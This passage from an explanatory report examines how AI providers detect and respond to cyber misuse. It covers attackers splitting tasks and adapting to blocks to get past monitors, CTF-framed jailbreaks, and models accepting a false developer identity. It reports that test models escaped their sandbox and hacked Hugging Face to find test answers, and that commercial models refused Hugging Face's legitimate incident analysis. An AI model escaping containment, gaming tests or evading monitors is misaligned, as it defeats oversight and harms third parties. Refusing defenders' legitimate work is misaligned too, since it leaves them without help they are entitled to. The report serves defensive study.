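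Account history can improve these odds considerably. If honest users return to familiar accounts and attackers always use new ones, the monitor can refuse certain parts to newcomers. With the study's larger set of 11,393 legitimate requests, this stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8% of those requests. If honest users also used new accounts, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of legitimate requests.

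The advantage disappears when attackers can retry. With familiar honest accounts and a 1% limit on wrongly blocked requests, no attacks succeeded when attackers had one attempt at each part, but 37% succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

The researchers then tested eight practical defenses, including an adapted version of the clustering monitor. They allowed each to block at most 1% of the legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, the best defense within those limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

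This seems to contradict the clustering monitor's results, but the two studies tested different conditions. The clustering study allowed more false positives, and its harmless traffic wasn't chosen to match the pieces of the attacks, whereas Sun and colleagues created honest requests for exactly the same pieces. Clustering can help when an attacker's requests have something unusual in common, but not when honest people are asking for the same pieces. Nobody outside the providers knows how often each situation occurs, because public datasets don't show which accounts belong together.

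### What providers do with what they find

Providers publish more about the accounts they ban than about how they link accounts. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the company summarized the activity of each one. It used the results to update its classifiers and the probes that read a model's activations. Anthropic also matched the cases to a public catalog of attackers' techniques and shared some findings through Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

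The 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail for a full assessment, so they can't show how many attackers the company missed or how many of its bans were mistakes.

A provider can also take further action after a ban. After removing the espionage group that kept notes between sessions, Anthropic added monitoring to find and ban related accounts. In a series of extortion cases, it contacted authorities, other companies and the victims. Anthropic also publishes indicators of compromise, but these help others only until the attackers change them, and AI can speed up those changes. A Russian espionage group in the same report used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

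### Traces at the target

The organization under attack sees a different part of the evidence. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, June 2026) describes attacks that the cloud-security company Sysdig observed from ten network addresses. The attackers' software labeled its traffic as part of a capture-the-flag contest or a hunt for a known vulnerability. Similar labels appeared in passwords and in the names of access keys, where they gave the attackers no benefit.

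Clark thinks the attackers told a coding assistant they were playing in a contest, and the assistant carried that wording into the code. This is plausible, especially since the labels appear in places where people rarely put them. But Sysdig couldn't see the prompts, so it can't confirm that anyone told this story or that it was necessary. Two apparently separate operators used exactly the same label in attacks on the same kind of software. Clark thinks they probably got it independently by giving a model similar prompts. A shared tool seems at least as likely, since models choose their words partly at random.

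These labels are easy to search for, and a target can find them without knowing which AI service the attacker used. But an attacker who reads about them can remove them in minutes. Until then, the labels may help the attacker, because Sysdig found that they led AI traffic-analysis tools to treat the attacks as harmless.

Evidence at the target matters most when the attacker has left the provider's service. Mascellino (2026), reporting on the Talos logs in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, notes that safeguards failed across models and platforms, so an attacker who loses one account can continue elsewhere. The first provider can't see what the attacker does next unless another company shares that information. If the attacker runs an uncensored model at home, no provider has a log, and the target may not find a contest label either, because the attacker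 doesn't need a cover story to use such a model.

An attacker with a local model may still need a hosted one, though. In the clustering study, a weaker open model solved none of a set of hard security exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% when it could give narrow tasks to GPT-5.2. The stronger model's provider would see those tasks, but not the plan that connected them.

### How long to keep the records

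A provider can link two sessions only while it has a record of both. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, someone who asked for one part of a job every six weeks would never have two parts on file at once. Keeping all conversations for years would let it link those requests, but would also expose the private conversations of millions of innocent people to leaks, legal demands and snooping by employees.

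Some of the designs need less than a full transcript. The 2025 monitor keeps at most 30 prompts per user, and Magnet's inventory is a list of yes-or-no entries that a provider could keep after deleting the conversations. The list would reveal less than the conversations, but it would still be a lasting record of what a person might be able to do. If it were wrong, neither the user nor the provider could check it against the original conversations.

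Zero-data-retention agreements leave the provider with little or nothing to link later, so it depends on those customers to watch their own users.

### Choosing a response

Because most alarms can be false when attacks are rare, providers need responses that do little damage when a warning is wrong.

| Response | What an attacker can learn | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Usually nothing | A stranger may read private conversations |
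| Stricter thresholds | Which requests no longer work, especially by comparing accounts | More refusals of legitimate work |
| Slower service or a cap on requests | Little from a short delay, but a fixed cap is obvious | Lost time and broken automated work |
| Suspension | That the provider has noticed the account | Loss of access, sometimes for a whole organization |
| Notifying victims or authorities | Nothing until someone acts on it | An investigation that the provider can't call off |

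Attackers can succeed far more often by learning from which requests are blocked. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who was told only whether each request had been allowed or blocked. The attacker used a standard learning algorithm to choose among different wordings and account patterns, and its success rate reached 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted. The provider learned much less from the same decisions, because a block doesn't reveal whether the person it stopped was an attacker.

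This favors quiet measures while the evidence is weak. The attacker learns nothing from closer review, and delaying an account suspension makes it harder for them to work out which suspicious request caused it. But the attacker may get what they want in the meantime. If the next answer could do serious harm, the provider should block it, even though the attacker can learn something from the block.

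Caps and suspensions limit attempts only per account. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success and the provider allows ten a day. An attacker with one account reaches even odds of success on the fourth day, while someone with ten accounts reaches them on the first. If the provider instead suspends each account after ten attempts, the attacker needs five or six accounts on average. Getting that many is a minor nuisance if accounts are free, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a payment method the provider hasn't seen before.

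Telling the account's owner about a warning helps some attackers, but it is the best response when someone has stolen a key. The owner can then cancel the key, whereas a suspension would punish the victim without telling them why. The provider can give the time and general nature of the activity and ask whether the owner recognizes it, without identifying the request that triggered the warning.

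## Checking identity and permission outside the conversation

Session monitors raise many alarms about real security engineers. The obvious remedy is to have those engineers prove who they are, but a model can't establish that by asking more questions. A service can instead judge the content of a request regardless of who sent it, verify people before they start work, or require permission when software tries to carry out an action.

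### When the model writes its own identity test

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) studied what happens when a user asks a model to check the user's identity claim by asking questions. They told each of five models that they had helped develop it, and none accepted the claim alone. They then asked each model for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. They answered any it wrote and asked it to judge the claim.

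| Model | Bare claim | Response to the request for a test | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Wrote questions, but said they could show only knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Claude | Rejected | Declined to write a test | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Wrote and graded a test | Accepted the user as its developer |

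Abbas and Xu prepared the answers outside the models, from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Qwen still treated the answers as going beyond public knowledge and greeted the user as a member of its original team. Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private performance measures, but the model had no record of the correct answers.

A test like this can show that someone knows the subject. To authenticate a person, a service has to compare something they present, such as a signed credential, with a record they can't alter. Here a single model selected the questions, set the criteria for a convincing answer, and graded the result. Harder questions wouldn't help, because an impostor can get good answers from leaked documents, a colleague or another model. Suppose 90% of real developers would pass and 80% of impostors would too. If 1 claimant in 1,000 is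 real, only about 1 in 890 of those who pass is real.

Accepting the claimed identity didn't appear to give the user new access or change the models' safety rules. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that it had done neither. This is fairly weak evidence because a model can describe its own behavior wrongly. Sending the same restricted requests before and after the model accepted the identity would have been a better test. Llama refused the direct requests it received, including ones for server names and access keys. But it also began claiming to see the settings of the system it was running on, and some of its descriptions didn't match the researchers' computer.

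The study is small and staged. It reports one outcome per model, and the questions and answers differed each time, so three acceptances out of five do not establish a failure rate. The user also claimed to be the model's developer, and models might respond differently to someone who claims to be a penetration tester.

The verdict would matter more if other software saved it. A product that summarizes conversations might store the user as a verified developer, and a later session would treat this as an established fact. Abbas and Xu didn't observe this step, but the fraudster in the Talos logs got much the same benefit by saving a false note in a model's memory. Abbas and Xu recommend letting only a separate authentication system set a user's identity, and recording with each stored identity who issued it and when it expires.

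### Judging the request and ignoring who sent it

In the framework that Linder and colleagues published in February 2026, security experts rate each request on five criteria and disregard the user's stated purpose, so no one has to verify who the user is.

In one of their paired cases, two users ask how to make a program start automatically, one when someone logs in to a Windows computer and the other when a certain network device starts up. This is the persistence question again, but malware isn't mentioned. Three established catalogs of attack techniques and stages classify the two requests the same way, but the experts' ratings differ on three of the five criteria.

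| Criterion | What it measures | Windows computer | Network device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | 1 to 3 years' experience | 10 years or more |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
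| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The Windows request is less worrying because administrators often need the answer and antivirus software would probably detect misuse. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask about the network device, and misuse there is harder to detect.

The same ratings can lead to different decisions, depending on the operator's policy. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both users. A policy that gave more weight to how often honest people make a request could answer the Windows user and refuse the other.

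Both requests in their other pair describe the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copying them, and deleting the access logs. Three leading models refused when the introduction was openly malicious and complied when it wasn't. The experts rated the actions the same way under either introduction, as contributing meaningfully to an attack and having little defensive use. A content-based policy would therefore treat the two requests alike, and a cautious one would refuse both.

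A service can still take an admission of malice into account, since honest users have little reason to make one. A sensible policy could count stated intent against a request but not in its favor.

The framework relies on experts who rated requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective. They also didn't measure how many attacks or honest requests a policy built on the ratings would block. Because the framework rates each request alone, a user can get around it by splitting a task into several requests. A request also gets the same rating whether it comes from a stranger or a hospital's security team, so a policy strict enough for the stranger will block some work the team needs to do.

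### Verifying professionals in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer fewer refusals to security professionals who prove their identity. OpenAI's program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who provide more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak. The terms below come from OpenAI's description of Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood around the start of December 2026.

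| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Paid plan, identity check |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, review together with the US government |
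| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Standard refusals remain on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized assessments, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Applicants must provide more evidence for higher levels of access. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recent entry in the CVE list, a public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. A company's internal team must confirm, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

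At every level, including the highest, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also stay the same. OpenAI bans dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Its reduced refusals stay off until the user or an administrator turns them on.

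The technician with the malware question could apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which both cover malware analysis, but both companies warn approved users to expect some refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes industry complaints that even after users are verified, models may answer a request in full one day and refuse it another.

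Approval also limits whose systems a security firm can test and who can use the model. Anthropic's approval levels apply by default to work on an organization's own systems, with an exception for independent bug-bounty work within a program's rules. A firm that tests clients' systems needs separate approval, and its clients usually receive finished reports and never prompt the model themselves. OpenAI lets approved users test other people's systems with explicit authorization, but doesn't let them share their access with customers.

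### Permission that the tool checks

A verified engineer may have permission to test one server but not another. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue that neither authenticating an agent nor delegating power to it shows that a particular request is allowed. Someone has to check each request when the agent makes it.

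A company might hire an engineer to test a practice server for one week. The company issues a credential that names the engineer's agent, the server, the permitted kind of test and the end date. Before the testing tool sends any traffic, a gateway (a checkpoint between the agent and its tools) compares the proposed action with the credential. If the agent tries to test a different server, the gateway blocks the test, even if the user has convinced the model that the contract covers that server.

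Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández express the rule as four conditions that must all hold:

Authorized = agent matches AND request matches AND context matches AND policy is satisfied

The agent and request checks prevent an approval from being used by another agent or for a different action. The context might include the time or the state of the system, so a test allowed on a practice server would be blocked once the server held customer data. Each approval also carries a single-use number, which stops anyone from replaying it.

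In their design, the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. The gateway can then confirm that the engineer meets the policy without seeing, for example, the terms of the contract. A simpler system could use signed credentials and let the gateway read everything.

The published prototype covers only part of this. It omits the context check, and the proof concerns the action the agent asked to perform. The two researchers do not resolve the separate problem of whether the software then performs exactly that action.

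A larger limit is that a gateway works only if the person running the agent can't bypass it. The operators of GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico controlled their own software, and nothing required it to get the victims' permission. An external check can therefore protect a company from mistakes by its own agents or misuse of them, but it protects outside targets only if the AI provider also controls the agent's access to the network. It also can't stop a user from following written instructions by hand.

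### Stolen accounts and exceeded permission

If a policy considers only content, everyone gets the same answers, so a thief gains no extra ones by stealing a professional's account. Verified access makes such an account more valuable, so both companies have tightened sign-in. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, a small device whose secret can't be copied, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15.

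Those rules would have helped in the case where criminals used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks, because a seven-day key would have cut them off within a week unless they could also steal its replacement. A physical key protects less if malware takes over the owner's computer after sign-in. Even then, a credential tied to one server limits the damage, since the thief could use it only for the tests and dates specified in it.

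Identity checks do little to prevent misuse by the account holder. The extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties might have passed one. Anthropic requires most enrolled users to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and both companies' terms forbid unauthorized work, but these measures mostly take effect after the misuse has happened. An internal team also makes its promise to approve every test when it applies, before most of those tests exist.

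Content rules stop someone who falsely claims permission only if the requested action is too dangerous to allow for anyone. Testing a password is the same action on a client's server and on a stranger's, but a gateway can distinguish the two cases because it has the list of permitted targets. The gateway still depends on whoever issues the credentials, and a dishonest employee with that power could approve their own attack.

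### The researcher without an employer

Someone who finds flaws in open-source software at home can be as skilled and honest as a company's staff. Individuals can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither company accepts their applications for its higher levels. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, which is often what a bug-bounty hunter needs. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, but the line between confirming a vulnerability and developing an exploit isn't always clear. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

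Registering a business may help someone qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name as evidence, which could suit a one-person firm with a published discovery. A small firm without a credit or accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements make fraud harder, but meeting them depends on money and professional standing as well as honesty.

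Some grounds for rejection are unrelated to the applicant's conduct. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organization works in, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Daybreak isn't available in every region. A provider has reason to worry that a government could seize an approved account, but an honest researcher in an affected country can't remove that risk by supplying better documents.

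Applicants also have limited ways to challenge a mistake. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI invited the affected Daybreak Blue users to reapply after removing their access, but didn't promise to restore it.

Permission tied to a target could be fairer to independent researchers, because an employer wouldn't have to vouch for them. A bounty program could issue a credential to anyone who registers and accepts its rules. This would still leave out researchers who study products without a bounty program, though those researchers could often work on a copy they own.

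Rejected researchers can also turn to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that current policies push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models.

### Defenders who need help during an attack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an AI agent inside its systems. The company wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

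The attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, so the defenders got easier access to OpenAI's models only after they had contained the attack.

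Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the break-in. OpenAI had been running a program since February that gave incident responders a verified way around its safeguards, although SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, said no leading provider offered one. Such a program mainly helps those who join before an attack. Anthropic currently aims to review Defense Access applications in two days, and the Hugging Face intruder spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

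Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data from leaving the company. Bianco (2026) similarly urges security teams to rely less on restricted models in *The safety penalty*. This is good advice for an organization with suitable hardware and staff. A small clinic or school probably has neither, so it would depend more on commercial services that might refuse its requests.

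A provider could check a company's identity in advance and let it activate wider access during an attack, with a time limit and closer monitoring. If emergency access required only a claim to be under attack, attackers could get it too.

Better judgment of content could also have helped here, without any identity check. Reconstructing a timeline from a log helps defenders far more than it would help a new attack, even when the log is full of malicious commands. Filters seem to give too much weight to the dangerous text in a request and too little to what the user wants done with it. That would fit the high refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found for malware analysis. A filter that took the task into account would still need to block a request to improve a pasted-in attack program.
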